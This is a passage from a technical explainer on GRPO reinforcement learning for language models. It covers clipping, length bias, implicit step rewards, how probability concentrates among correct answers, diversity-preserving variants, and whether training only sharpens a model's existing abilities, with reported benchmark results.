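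When a run makes several updates per batch, the policy can therefore overshoot the clipping limit. In practice, the answers that are not clipped still contribute gradients, so the overshoot can be smaller or larger than in this calculation. With one update per batch, the problem doesn't arise because clipping never takes effect. Fontana and colleagues suggest that training might work without clipping.

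AdamW also divides each parameter's gradient by a different number, so its steps do not follow the gradient of the arcsine objective or of any other objective. When two prompts push the same parameters in different directions, this can change which prompt the model improves on. Zhou and colleagues leave modern optimisers for future work.

### Answer length and shared openings

The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a long answer counts less than one in a short answer. In a group of eight with two correct answers, the advantage of a correct answer is 1.73. Each of its tokens gets a weight of 0.0087 if the answer has 200 tokens and 0.0022 if it has 800. For wrong answers of the same lengths, the weights are −0.0029 and −0.0007. GRPO therefore reinforces short correct answers more than long ones, and discourages short wrong answers more than long ones.

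This invalidates the derivation of the arcsine, which requires all correct answers to share one multiplier and all wrong answers to share another. The update now depends on the length of the answers as well as on how often they are correct. Zhou and colleagues also leave this case open.

Length weights also affect text that all the answers share. Suppose a group consists of a correct answer with 200 tokens and a wrong one with 800, with advantages of +1 and −1, and both begin with the same sentence. With equal token weights, the two updates to the shared sentence cancel. With length weights, they add up to 1/200 − 1/800 = 0.00375, so the sentence becomes more likely even though both answers contain it. If the correct answer were the longer one, the sentence would become less likely. Fontana and colleagues show that any unequal weighting has this kind of effect on shared openings.

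Many implementations avoid the length bias of the original GRPO formula by giving every token the same weight. DAPO does this, and Sullivan and Koller (2025) note in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that TRL's GRPO trainer uses the DAPO form.

### Rewards for individual steps

Sullivan and Koller prove that, with equal token weights, GRPO's loss for answers with a shared opening is equal to one in which each shared stretch of text earns the mean reward of the answers that contain it. This resembles training with a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an answer, even though GRPO normally receives only a score for the final result.

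Suppose that, in the earlier group of eight with two correct answers, three answers begin with the same sentence and one of them is correct. The tokens in that sentence have the same gradient in all three answers, so only the sum of the three advantages matters. That sum is 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 ≈ 0.58, or 0.19 per answer. Standardising the mean reward of the three answers, ⅓, gives the same value, (0.333 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 0.19.

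The theorem assumes one update per batch. With several updates, clipping can break the equality because it affects right and wrong answers differently, even on tokens they share.

Sullivan and Koller found shared openings in 99.8% of 6,700 groups of six and in all 1,100 groups of 36. A group counts even if its shared opening is only one token long, so these figures don't show how much of the text the implicit step rewards affect. The shared portion grew as training progressed and the model's answers became more alike.

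The equivalence adds no information to the training signal. A trained process reward model scores a step by its content, while GRPO's implicit score is the average result of the few sampled answers that contain that step. Still, the equivalence shows that GRPO can credit good openings even though it scores only whole answers, and that treating each answer as a single choice loses nothing at the first update.

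Sullivan and Koller also argue from the implicit scores that GRPO has a flaw. It makes an opening that usually leads to failure less likely, even if the best answer in the group begins that way, and this effect is multiplied by the number of answers that share the opening. They tested this with the small language model GPT-2 on a tree of four left-or-right choices. The target path earned 1, every other path with the same first step earned −1, and the remaining paths earned 0.7. With all paths equally likely, the target's first step earns −0.75 on average. GRPO found the target path early in training, but by the end it took that path 0% of the time on average over five runs.

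Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. It took the target path 75% of the time in the same test. But a shared token has to count once for each answer that contains it for the sum to estimate the gradient of the expected reward, so the multiplication is not an estimation error. GRPO fails in this test because following that gradient leads the model to settle on a worse policy. λ-GRPO does not follow that gradient exactly, which probably gives the model more time to learn the rest of the path before it abandons the opening.

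λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at an average accuracy of 51.8% over five benchmarks. Without a KL penalty, it rose to 55.8% with λ-GRPO and fell to 48.4% with GRPO. With the penalty at β = 0.04, it reached 57.4% with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with GRPO. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, λ-GRPO averaged 10.0% and GRPO 8.4% without the penalty, while λ-GRPO averaged 9.7% and GRPO 10.0% with it. The error margins reach 9 points on the 30-problem AIME set, so individual comparisons are weak evidence.

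### Where each result applies

| Result | What it assumes | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO maximises the average arcsine transform | Large groups, fresh samples, equal token weights | Small groups give a flatter transform. Stale samples add a bias that shrinks with the learning rate. The effect of length weights on the objective is open. |
| Stationary policies with a KL penalty | Small steps, no clipping | Clipping leaves them in place. Eight passes per batch shifted the probabilities by up to 0.074. |
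| Success ends above the reference policy's | Full maximisation in every round, exact KL penalty | The improvement bound gives no guarantee, but samples up to ten updates old did no measurable harm. |
| GRPO's noise matches that of an oracle | Large groups, no standardisation, one update per batch | Standardisation makes the match approximate. Token-level ratios add bias. |
| The scale of the rewards doesn't matter under AdamW | No KL penalty, negligible stabilising constant | Scale changes the strength of the penalty unless GRPO standardises the rewards. |
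| Shared text earns its average reward | Equal token weights, one update per batch | Length weights and clipping break the equality. |

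## How does GRPO divide probability among the correct answers?

In theory, GRPO raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so at the optimum they keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. In practice, training concentrates on correct answers that were already common, because plain gradient steps widen the probability gap between the correct answer the policy samples most and the others. Several variants counteract this and improve pass@k for large k, but in one comparison a lower learning rate gave much of the same gain.

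### The ideal optimum keeps the odds

Suppose a prompt has three correct answers, A, B and C, which the reference policy gives 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, and it answers wrongly the other 65% of the time. The closed-form solutions derived earlier multiply the reference probabilities of A, B and C by the same factor, because all three earn the same reward. If the success rate doubles to 70%, the three answers rise to 40%, 20% and 10%, and their ratio stays at 4:2:1.

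As β shrinks, the success rate approaches 100% and the probabilities of the correct answers approach 57.1%, 28.6% and 14.3%. This limit is the reference policy conditioned on correctness, the distribution one gets by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every wrong answer. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the optimum of standard RLHF has this limit, and note that the limiting policy has the smallest KL(π‖π_ref) of all policies that always answer correctly.

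Only the penalty discourages changes in the odds among the correct answers, and it does so weakly. Let p be the policy's total probability of a correct answer, y its split among the correct answers, and y_ref the reference policy's split. KL(π‖π_ref) then contains the term p · KL(y‖y_ref), which is zero when the odds are unchanged. If the policy always gave A, this term would add 0.56β to the penalty. At β = 0.001, that is 0.00056, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

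Without the penalty, the objective depends only on the success probability, so a policy that always gives A scores the same as one that gives each correct answer a third of the time. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the objective as indifferent to the split. The split a run ends up with therefore depends on how the updates move the policy.

### Why plain gradient steps favour the commonest answer

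Suppose the policy is a softmax with one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer, so that π_i is proportional to e^{z_i}. Raising the log-probability of answer i pushes z_i up by 1 − π_i and every other logit z_j down by π_j. Averaged over samples, and using the fact that advantages average to zero, a plain gradient step with step size η gives

Δz_i = η π_i A_i

All correct answers have the same advantage, √((1 − p)/p), which is 1.36 at a success rate of 35%. But the policy samples A four times as often as C, so A's logit gets four times the push. The log-odds between two correct answers change by

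Δ log(π_A/π_B) = η √((1 − p)/p) · (π_A − π_B)

which is positive whenever A is the more common one.

A natural-gradient step avoids this. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, which cancels the factor π_i and leaves Δz_i = ηA_i. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that the resulting policy is proportional to π_i e^{ηA_i}. This is also the optimum found earlier for a KL penalty measured from the previous policy, with β = 1/η. Moving to that optimum at each step is called mirror ascent. Every correct answer's probability is multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between correct answers don't change. The same is true of Mroueh's recursion.

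Here is one step of each kind from the same starting point, with the natural-gradient step size chosen to reach the same success rate:

| | A | B | C | Wrong | Odds A : B : C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 4 : 2 : 1 |
| Plain gradient, η = 1 | 31.5% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 48.4% | 4.9 : 2.1 : 1 |
| Natural gradient, η = 0.33 | 29.5% | 14.8% | 7.4% | 48.4% | 4 : 2 : 1 |

All three correct answers gain probability under both steps. With the plain gradient, A gains more than its share.

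Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this process through training, in the limit of small steps and exact averages. For the shares y_i of the correct answers they derive

dy_i/dt = κ y_i ( y_i − Σ_j y_j² ), with κ = η√(p(1 − p))

This has the form of the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connected natural policy gradients to that equation. Under a natural gradient, all correct answers are equally fit, so their shares stay constant, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also notes. Under a plain gradient, an answer's fitness is its current share, so the average fitness is Σ_j y_j². In the example, this average is 0.43, so A grows because its share is 0.57, while B and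 C shrink because their shares are below 0.43.

Rad and colleagues conclude that the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all of it. Under the plain gradient, e^{−z_i}, where z_i is the logit of answer i, falls at the same speed for every correct answer. Suppose three correct answers, A, B and C, have initial weights e^{z_i} that scale to 4, 2 and 1, so their reciprocals are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The reciprocals fall by equal amounts, so when A's reaches zero, B's is 0.25 and C's is 0.75. B's weight therefore never exceeds 4 and C's never exceeds 1.33, while A's grows without limit and its share of the probability approaches 1.

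Tracking the success rate alongside the split gives these shares among the correct answers:

| Success rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 90% | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| 99% | 90% | 7% | 3% |

The concentration is stronger if the 65% probability of a wrong answer is spread over thousands of different answers. The policy samples each of them too rarely for training to lower its logit much, so most of the improvement comes from raising the logits of the correct answers, mainly A. At a success rate of 90%, A then has 96% of the probability on correct answers instead of 76%.

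GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all the logit updates for a prompt by the same number, which changes the speed of training but not the path. In this one-prompt model, plain policy gradient passes through the same splits of probability among the correct answers at the same success rates, so the division does not cause them.

A KL penalty of the usual size doesn't prevent this concentration either. For whole answers, GRPO's penalty adds β(π_ref(i) − π(i)) to the update of z_i. At β = 0.04, the upward push on C can't exceed 0.002 per unit step, whereas the reward initially pushes A up by 0.27. The resting point still has odds of 4 : 2 : 1, but a run would concentrate long before the penalty could restore those odds. Rad and colleagues label the odds-preserving flow "GRPO with KL regularization", but the KL term in that comparison measures divergence from the current policy,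 not from a fixed π_ref.

A language model's answers share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so raising the probability of one correct answer may also raise the probability of similar correct answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models concentrate probability in the same way.

### What small groups add

Lochab and colleagues describe the concentration as a cycle. The policy samples common correct answers more often, and each sample adds an equal push, so common answers get larger total updates. This increases their odds relative to rarer correct answers, so they appear more often in the next batch. Once an answer's probability falls far below 1/G, it stops appearing in groups of size G, so it gets no direct push and loses probability whenever the others gain.

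An unbiased estimate of the gradient requires sampling answers in proportion to their probability, although they call this start of the cycle a sampling bias. Probability becomes concentrated because those samples are combined with plain gradient steps on a softmax.

They tested the cycle on a softmax policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct, with 300 training steps and five random seeds per setting. Starting from odds of 4:2:1, the most common correct answer won every time. The entropy of the split, which measures how spread out it is, ended at about 16% of its maximum, roughly that of a 96:3:1 split. With milder odds of 1.5:1.2:1, the same answer always won and the entropy ended at 32%. With equal odds, the runs still collapsed, but one answer won three times and the other two won once each. Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no movement from equal shares, so random differences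 between groups must have started the collapse.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing a particular rare correct answer. For answer C, the probability is

(1 − π_C)^G − (p − π_C)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the probability that C is absent. The other two remove groups that are all correct or all wrong. Small groups are often uniform and large groups usually contain C, so the probability peaks in between. The table sets the values for C in the running example beside the scores that Plyusov and colleagues measured after training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

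| Group size | Example: update without C | Measured pass@1 | Measured pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 63% | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | 63% | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2 | 70.1 |

Pass@256 is lowest at the common group size of 8, while pass@1 rises steadily with group size. The pattern fits the formula, but it has other possible explanations. With groups of two, many groups are uniform and the weight on ∇p is smaller, so the policy may have moved less. Missing C in some groups doesn't change the average update, because C gets a larger push in the groups that do contain it.

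Plyusov and colleagues also used GRPO to train models on mazes in which only one action sequence counted as correct, and pass@k still fell during training. A fall in pass@k can therefore come from prompts that the model has stopped solving, as well as from a narrower choice among correct answers.

### Concentration in language models

More direct evidence comes from the answers themselves. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with eight answers per prompt and β = 0.001. At intervals they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and counted the distinct openings, comparing only the first 300 characters. The ratio of distinct openings to answers fell from near 1 to 0.66 after 580 steps.

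They also found that, on AIME 2025, GRPO training shifted the correct answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model towards those that the base model already gave with high probability. The softmax model predicts this, since the initially common answer wins.

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, found the same thing for single tokens. As training went on, the policy sampled its top-ranked token more and more often, and the probabilities of the alternatives shrank. Both correct and wrong answers contribute to this shift. Lowering a sampled token's probability raises the others in proportion to their probability, so when the penalised token isn't the top-ranked one, the top-ranked one gains most.

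Kruszewski and colleagues looked at one theorem-proving test problem in detail. The model trained with GRPO, without a penalty or standardisation, produced 16 identical proofs for it.

### Variants that keep more answers

**Aiming for an equal split.** Lochab and colleagues' method, UCPO, replaces the objective for each prompt with

log p − τ KL(u‖y)

where u gives every correct answer the same share and τ sets the strength of the new term. For any positive τ, the only optimum is a policy that is always correct and splits its probability equally. In practice, UCPO keeps the total advantage of the correct answers in a group and moves a fraction τ of it towards the rarer ones, with weights proportional to 1/π. If a group contains A, B and C once each and τ is 0.2, their advantages are multiplied by 0.89, 0.97 and 1.14.

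An equal split is a sensible target if the answers are a handful of solution strategies, as Lochab and colleagues define them in their analysis of the collapse. It is less sensible if they are individual texts, because there are far more long correct texts than short ones, so nearly all the probability would go to very long answers. The weights, however, use the probabilities of individual texts. These can differ by many orders of magnitude, so with four correct answers in a group, the least likely one would typically get 1.6 times its usual advantage and the other three 0.8 times. UCPO did increase variety. The fraction of expressions in a correct answer that appeared in no other correct answer to the prompt rose from 0.18 to 0.22.

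**Rewarding unlikely answers.** *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) subtracts c · log π_base(o) from the reward of each correct answer o, where c is a small weight, so correct answers that the base model rarely gives get a higher reward. With an exact KL(π‖π_ref) penalty of weight β, the base model as reference and no standardisation, the optimum gives each correct answer a probability proportional to π_base^{1 − c/β}. Setting c = β/2 turns base-model odds of 4 : 2 : 1 into 2 : 1.4 : 1, and c = β makes them equal. Without a penalty, the optimum would put all its probability on the least likely correct answer.

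**Matching the base model's odds.** Kruszewski and colleagues train the policy to match an explicit target, the base model conditioned on correctness. Their method, α-DPG, minimises a divergence that ranges from KL(target‖π) at α = 0 to KL(π‖target) at α = 1. At α = 0.5, a correct answer's reward is √(target/π) − 1. In the running example at 99% success, the rewards are −0.20 for A, +0.97 for B and +1.34 for C, which push the split back towards 4 : 2 : 1.

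Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 10,000 problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tested it on 200 others. A setting of 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method they tried, and settings close to 1 matched the pass@1 of ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute GRPO's loss of variety to the direction of the divergence. But if a policy can represent the target exactly, every divergence in the family has that target as its optimum. The direction therefore matters only if the model can't represent the target or if the direction affects the course of training, and they leave open which of these explains the loss of variety.

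Other variants change the updates without stating a target for the split. ReCo divides each answer's contribution by G times the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Dividing by the answer's full probability would cancel the effect of frequent sampling, but would also give long answers enormous weights. The geometric mean gives a milder correction. An answer with a geometric mean of 0.8 gets only 12.5% more weight than one with 0.9.

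ReCo also replaces each token's importance ratio with p(1 − p)/(p_old(1 − p_old)), where p is the token's current probability and p_old its probability at sampling. If a token has gone from 99% to 99.5%, the usual ratio is 1.005 and ReCo's is 0.50, so ReCo halves the push on a choice that is already almost certain. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the answer weights alone raised average pass@64 from 65.8 to 68.1, the token ratios alone to 67.7, and both together to 68.9. Openings also stayed varied on the 7-billion-parameter model, with a distinct-opening ratio of 0.95 at the end of training.

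Peng and colleagues' method, CaSP, shares each positive update among the top-ranked next tokens instead of giving it all to the sampled one, and penalises the top-ranked token more strongly in wrong answers. In a simulated tree with six correct paths, GRPO ended up using only one. An entropy bonus kept all six, but accuracy fell to 48% because the bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers. CaSP kept all six with 100% accuracy. In language models, CaSP beat GRPO at every k on mathematics and logic benchmarks.

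F-GRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by a power of the fraction of wrong answers, usually the square root. All correct answers in the group still get the same advantage, so the objective still doesn't depend on how probability is divided among them. With large groups, the weight on ∇p becomes 1/√p, and the transform of p becomes 2√p instead of the arcsine. F-GRPO therefore slows training on prompts that the model already solves often, which gives probability less time to concentrate on particular correct answers.

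The table compares average scores on mathematics benchmarks. The F-GRPO, differential smoothing, learning-rate and KL rows come from Plyusov and colleagues' experiments with groups of eight.

| Change to GRPO | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@k | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 → 39.7 | 74.8 → 78.3 | 64 |
| UCPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 → 47.6 | 79.7 → 83.3 | 64 |
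| UCPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 → 33.9 | 68.4 → 73.2 | 64 |
| ReCo | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | similar | 65.8 → 68.9 | 64 |
| ReCo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | similar | 69.0 → 72.6 | 64 |
| ReCo | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | similar | 46.2 → 57.5 | 64 |
| F-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 → 38.6 | 64.1 → 70.3 | 256 |
| Differential smoothing | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 → 37.7 | 64.1 → 73.8 | 256 |
| Lower learning rate | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 → 37.8 | 64.1 → 69.2 | 256 |
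| KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 → 37.2 | 64.1 → 72.0 | 256 |

Lowering the learning rate produced 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained on pass@256, and an ordinary KL penalty produced a larger gain than F-GRPO. Gains in pass@k over a GRPO baseline are therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation of why probability concentrates, unless the comparison includes these simple controls. Differential smoothing, which directly rewards unlikely correct answers, had the highest pass@256 in the same comparison.

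### Correctness or the base model's own likelihood

The ideal optimum of GRPO is easy to confuse with the power distribution, which is proportional to π_base^α with α above 1. The ideal optimum reweights answers by whether the grader passes them. The power distribution reweights them by how likely the base model already finds them, and needs no grader. If the base model is also the reference policy, the running example gives:

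| | A | B | C | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| Conditioned on correctness | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 88.9% |
| Plain-gradient training at 99% success | 89% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 1% |

On this prompt, the power distribution lowers the success rate from 35% to 11%, because the base model's most likely answer is wrong. It would raise the success rate if the most likely answer were correct.

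The last row resembles both distributions. Like the conditioned distribution, it nearly eliminates the wrong answer, even though the base model preferred that answer. Among the correct answers, it favours the one the base model preferred, as a power distribution would, though no single exponent reproduces its odds of 34 : 2.8 : 1. When the base model has no preference among the correct answers, a power distribution gives them equal probability, but training in Lochab and colleagues' simulation picked one at random.

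## Do the theorems imply that GRPO can only sharpen existing abilities?

The theorems do not imply this, unless "sharpening" includes every gain on a prompt that the model could in principle already solve. In theory, GRPO raises the success probability on any training prompt where that probability starts above zero, as it practically always does for a language model. In a real run, a gain on a hard prompt depends on whether the run ever samples a correct answer and on how training on other prompts changes the model. The theorems do not cover either factor, because they assume unlimited samples and treat each prompt separately.

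### What "sharpening" means

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that moves a base model towards answers with a higher self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. Its theory uses the simplest such score, log π_base(o|q), so a fully sharpened model always gives the base model's most likely answer.

Huang and colleagues argue that training a model on its own output can help by reducing the computation needed to find a good answer, even though the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that such training can't create new information. Finding the model's most likely complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model can therefore contain a good answer that it rarely samples, and training can make that answer easy to produce.

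Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, connect this to the power distribution. If the reward is log π_base and the base model is also the reference policy, the optimum of standard RLHF is proportional to

π_base · e^{(log π_base)/β} = π_base^{1 + 1/β}

This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, it squares every probability and rescales.

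Increasing α improves accuracy when the correct answers tend to have higher probability under the base model. The success probability changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log π_base under the power distribution. In the earlier example with correct answers A, B and C, this covariance is −0.36 at α = 1, which is why the power distribution lowered the success rate. If the reward comes from a grader instead, the success probability p changes with 1/β at a rate of p(1 − p), which is never negative.

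*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) describes the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on outputs the base model already finds plausible. It compares the optima of several objectives. Maximising likelihood alone gives the base model's most likely answer. Maximising the grader's reward, with a penalty for moving away from a tempered base model, gives a policy proportional to π_base^α · e^{r/β}. The ideal optimum of GRPO with the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty has the same form, with α = 1 and a different weight on the reward.

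Many papers use "sharpening" more loosely, to mean raising the odds of answers that the base model can already give. Ideal GRPO does this, but it need not narrow the distribution. An early version of *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) stated as a theorem that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards never raises the entropy of the output distribution. The revised version contains a counterexample. If a model is wrong 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, an update that multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine gives an even split, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693.

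### The argument from zero success

The argument that GRPO can only sharpen existing abilities starts from prompts the base model never solves. In Mroueh's recursion, a success probability of zero stays at zero. The early version of *The Invisible Leash* generalised this into a theorem that training can't give positive probability to any correct answer that has zero probability under the base model. In the limit of large k, the trained model's pass@k therefore can't exceed the base model's.

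Davis and Recht point out informally that fine-tuning can't make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can generate correct answers. A model that can't generate them can still improve if the engineer writes solutions or puts hints in the prompts, but the new ability then comes partly from the engineer.

The argument is valid, but its premise almost never holds, because a language model gives every string of tokens a positive probability. Exact zeros appear only if the sampler cuts off rare tokens. Otherwise p is positive, and pass@k approaches 1 as k grows for both the base model and the trained model, so the limit on pass@k is trivial.

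Wu and colleagues therefore define expansion in terms of practical access, counting it as expansion when the probability of a correct answer rises from below a small cutoff, such as 0.0001, to above it. Under this definition, ideal GRPO can expand what a model solves. For example, if a prompt has a success probability of 0.00005 and β = 0.1, the recursion makes success almost certain. The same update also counts as sharpening in the loose sense.

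The early version also had a theorem meant to show that such jumps are unlikely. Without extra exploration, it bounds the probability of a rare answer after an update by

e^{1/β} ( τ + √(2δ) )

where τ is the cutoff that defines "rare" and δ is the largest KL(π‖π_ref) that the policy had before the update. The bound says something only if it is below 1. At β = 1, that requires δ below 0.068, but raising the success rate on one prompt from 20% to 68%, as the GRPO recursion does at that β, already takes a divergence of 0.54. At β = 0.1, δ would have to be below about one in a billion. The bound therefore rules out very little at the settings that people use.

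### The limit set by sampling

A prompt with a tiny success probability contributes nothing to the reward part of the update until some group contains a correct answer. A group of G answers contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16:

| Success probability p | Groups with at least one success | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
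| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

If a training set had 10,000 prompts with p = 0.01%, one pass through it would produce a success on about 16 of them.

One success also raises a prompt's success probability only slightly. Suppose a single parameter sets the log-odds of success on a prompt. A group of 16 with one correct answer has a reward standard deviation of 0.242, so it raises the log-odds by 0.242 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the success probability goes from 0.01% to 0.0127%. Reaching 1% takes 19 such groups, and because most groups contain no success, it takes about 2,900 groups in all. Mroueh's idealised recursion makes the same increase in a few rounds.

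The same limit applies to measurement. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a question 8,192 times in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability is 0.037%. At that rate, about one in 170 groups of 16 samples would contain a success. An experimenter could reasonably call the question unsolvable for the base model, yet a long training run could sample a correct answer and amplify it. A trained model's success on such a question therefore doesn't establish that the base model had no chance of solving it.

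### Gains that come from other prompts

The table treats each prompt as if it had to rescue itself, but training on other prompts also changes it through the shared parameters. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, measure this with the inner product of two success gradients:

κ(q, q') = ∇p(q) · ∇p(q')

A small step of size η that raises p(q) changes p(q') by about η κ(q, q'). The prompts interfere positively if κ(q, q') > 0 and negatively if κ(q, q') < 0.

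For a hard prompt, κ is small because ∇p(q') shrinks with p(q'). The change in log-odds is more informative, since it divides κ by p(q')(1 − p(q')) and doesn't vanish when success is rare. Suppose each step on easier prompts adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a hard prompt that the model solves 0.01% of the time. After 700 steps, its odds are about 1,100 times as high and its success probability is about 10%, even if no group ever contained a correct answer to it. At that point, about 81% of groups of 16 contain a success, so the prompt can improve through its own samples.

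Positive interference between prompts could let GRPO teach a model to solve problems it cannot solve by sampling, for example if training on easy problems strengthens a step that hard ones also need. The theorems on stationary policies and success amplification do not cover this effect. Interference can also be negative, and then the model gets worse on hard prompts, with no successes on those prompts to counteract the decline.

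### A prediction for pass@k

Pass@k on a prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p, so training that raises p on every prompt also raises average pass@k for every k. Wu and colleagues prove this for the ideal update, with the base model as a fixed reference. The theory that GRPO amplifies success therefore also predicts that the base model never overtakes the trained one at large k.

Concentration on one correct answer doesn't change the prediction, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of the correct answers. A model that solves a prompt 90% of the time, always with the same answer, has a higher pass@k on it than a model that solves it 40% of the time in total with ten different answers.

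Sampling noise doesn't change it either, at least in the softmax model with a separate logit for each answer. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the normalising terms cancel at the first update on fresh samples without a KL penalty. The update raises the logits of the sampled correct answers, lowers those of the sampled wrong ones and leaves the rest unchanged. A group with both correct and wrong answers raises p, and a group with only one kind leaves it unchanged. In its summary of the debate, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) lists the loss of rare successes from small groups as an explanation for falling pass@k. Missing successes explain why p fails to rise on a hard prompt, but they can't make it fall on their own.

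If pass@k falls at large k in experiments, p must have fallen on some of the tested prompts. The cause could be negative interference or a failure to generalise, since the benchmarks usually consist of prompts outside the training set.

The earlier example of two competing prompts produces the effect with GRPO working exactly as designed. Every point gained on prompt A costs two points on prompt B, and training starts at 15% on A and 30% on B. With groups of eight, GRPO moves to 0% on A and 60% on B:

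| k | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 61.9% | 48.7% |
| 16 | 96.1% | 50.0% |

The trained model is better with one or two attempts and worse with three or more. Barakat and colleagues study the reverse case, where training for pass@k lowers pass@1. On any single prompt, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, since pass@k only gives more weight to prompts with low success rates. The two objectives conflict only when the extra weight falls on prompts that interfere negatively with the rest.

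Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, argue that reinforcement learning from a model's own samples tends to produce this kind of loss. An update on answer o to prompt q, with advantage A, changes the log-probability of answer o' to prompt q' by approximately

η · A · ( ∇log π(o|q) · ∇log π(o'|q') )

Prompts that the base model often solves supply most of the correct answers, so they dominate the updates. If these updates interfere negatively with other prompts, correct answers to those prompts become less likely and are sampled even less often, until the model does well on a smaller set of problems. Nguyen and colleagues call this "winner-take-all".

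The mechanism is plausible, but the inner product can have either sign, so the argument doesn't prove that training narrows what a model can solve. The paper's measure of interference also doesn't separate a loss of ability from a shift between correct answers. It tracks the log-probability of particular correct answers that the base model sampled, which can fall because the model now prefers a different correct answer to the same prompt. In the earlier softmax example, the probability of the rarest correct answer falls from 5% to 2.6% while the success rate rises from 35% to 99%.

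### Shrinkage first, expansion later?

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that each side is right about a different stage of training. For one-token answers, with no clipping or KL penalty, they derive an expected logit update that reduces to the plain-gradient step from the previous section when the advantages average to zero. The logit of an answer that the policy rarely gives therefore hardly changes, however good the answer is.

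The simulation by Yao, Yu and colleagues has three possible answers: a common one with a positive reward, a rare one with a higher reward and a wrong one with no reward. Early in training, the common answer becomes more probable at the expense of the wrong one, while the rare answer's probability stays the same. They identify this stage with shrinking abilities. Once the wrong answer has almost disappeared, the common answer has a negative advantage whenever it appears in a group with the rare one, because its reward is lower, and the rare answer becomes the most probable. They identify this stage with expanding abilities, and count a prompt as gained when the probability of a correct answer passes 1/k, which corresponds to a pass@k of about 63%.

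The second stage can be very slow. With rewards of 0.5 and 1, groups of two answers and the paper's step size of 0.1, the rare answer takes about 2,200 steps to go from 1% to 50%, and about 200,000 if it starts from 0.01%. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cut both step counts to a quarter.

More seriously, the second stage requires the rare answer to receive a higher reward than the common one. With pass-or-fail rewards, both receive 1, so once the model stops producing the wrong answer, every advantage is zero and training on that prompt stops. Yao, Yu and colleagues suggest that importance ratios create differences between positive rewards. But these ratios equal 1 at the first update on a batch, and in later updates they exceed 1 for answers that have just become more likely, which favours the common answer. Their account therefore fits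 graded rewards, such as a bonus for shorter or clearer solutions, much better than pass-or-fail rewards.

With pass-or-fail rewards, a late expansion would have to come from training on some prompts improving the model on others. Once the model always solves the easy prompts, every answer in their groups gets the same reward and those groups stop contributing, so a growing share of the updates comes from prompts that it solves only sometimes. If training on the easy prompts has raised the success rate on harder ones, longer training could teach the model to solve those too. The single-prompt analysis of Yao, Yu and colleagues doesn't cover this case, which depends on whether training on one prompt helps or hurts the model on others.

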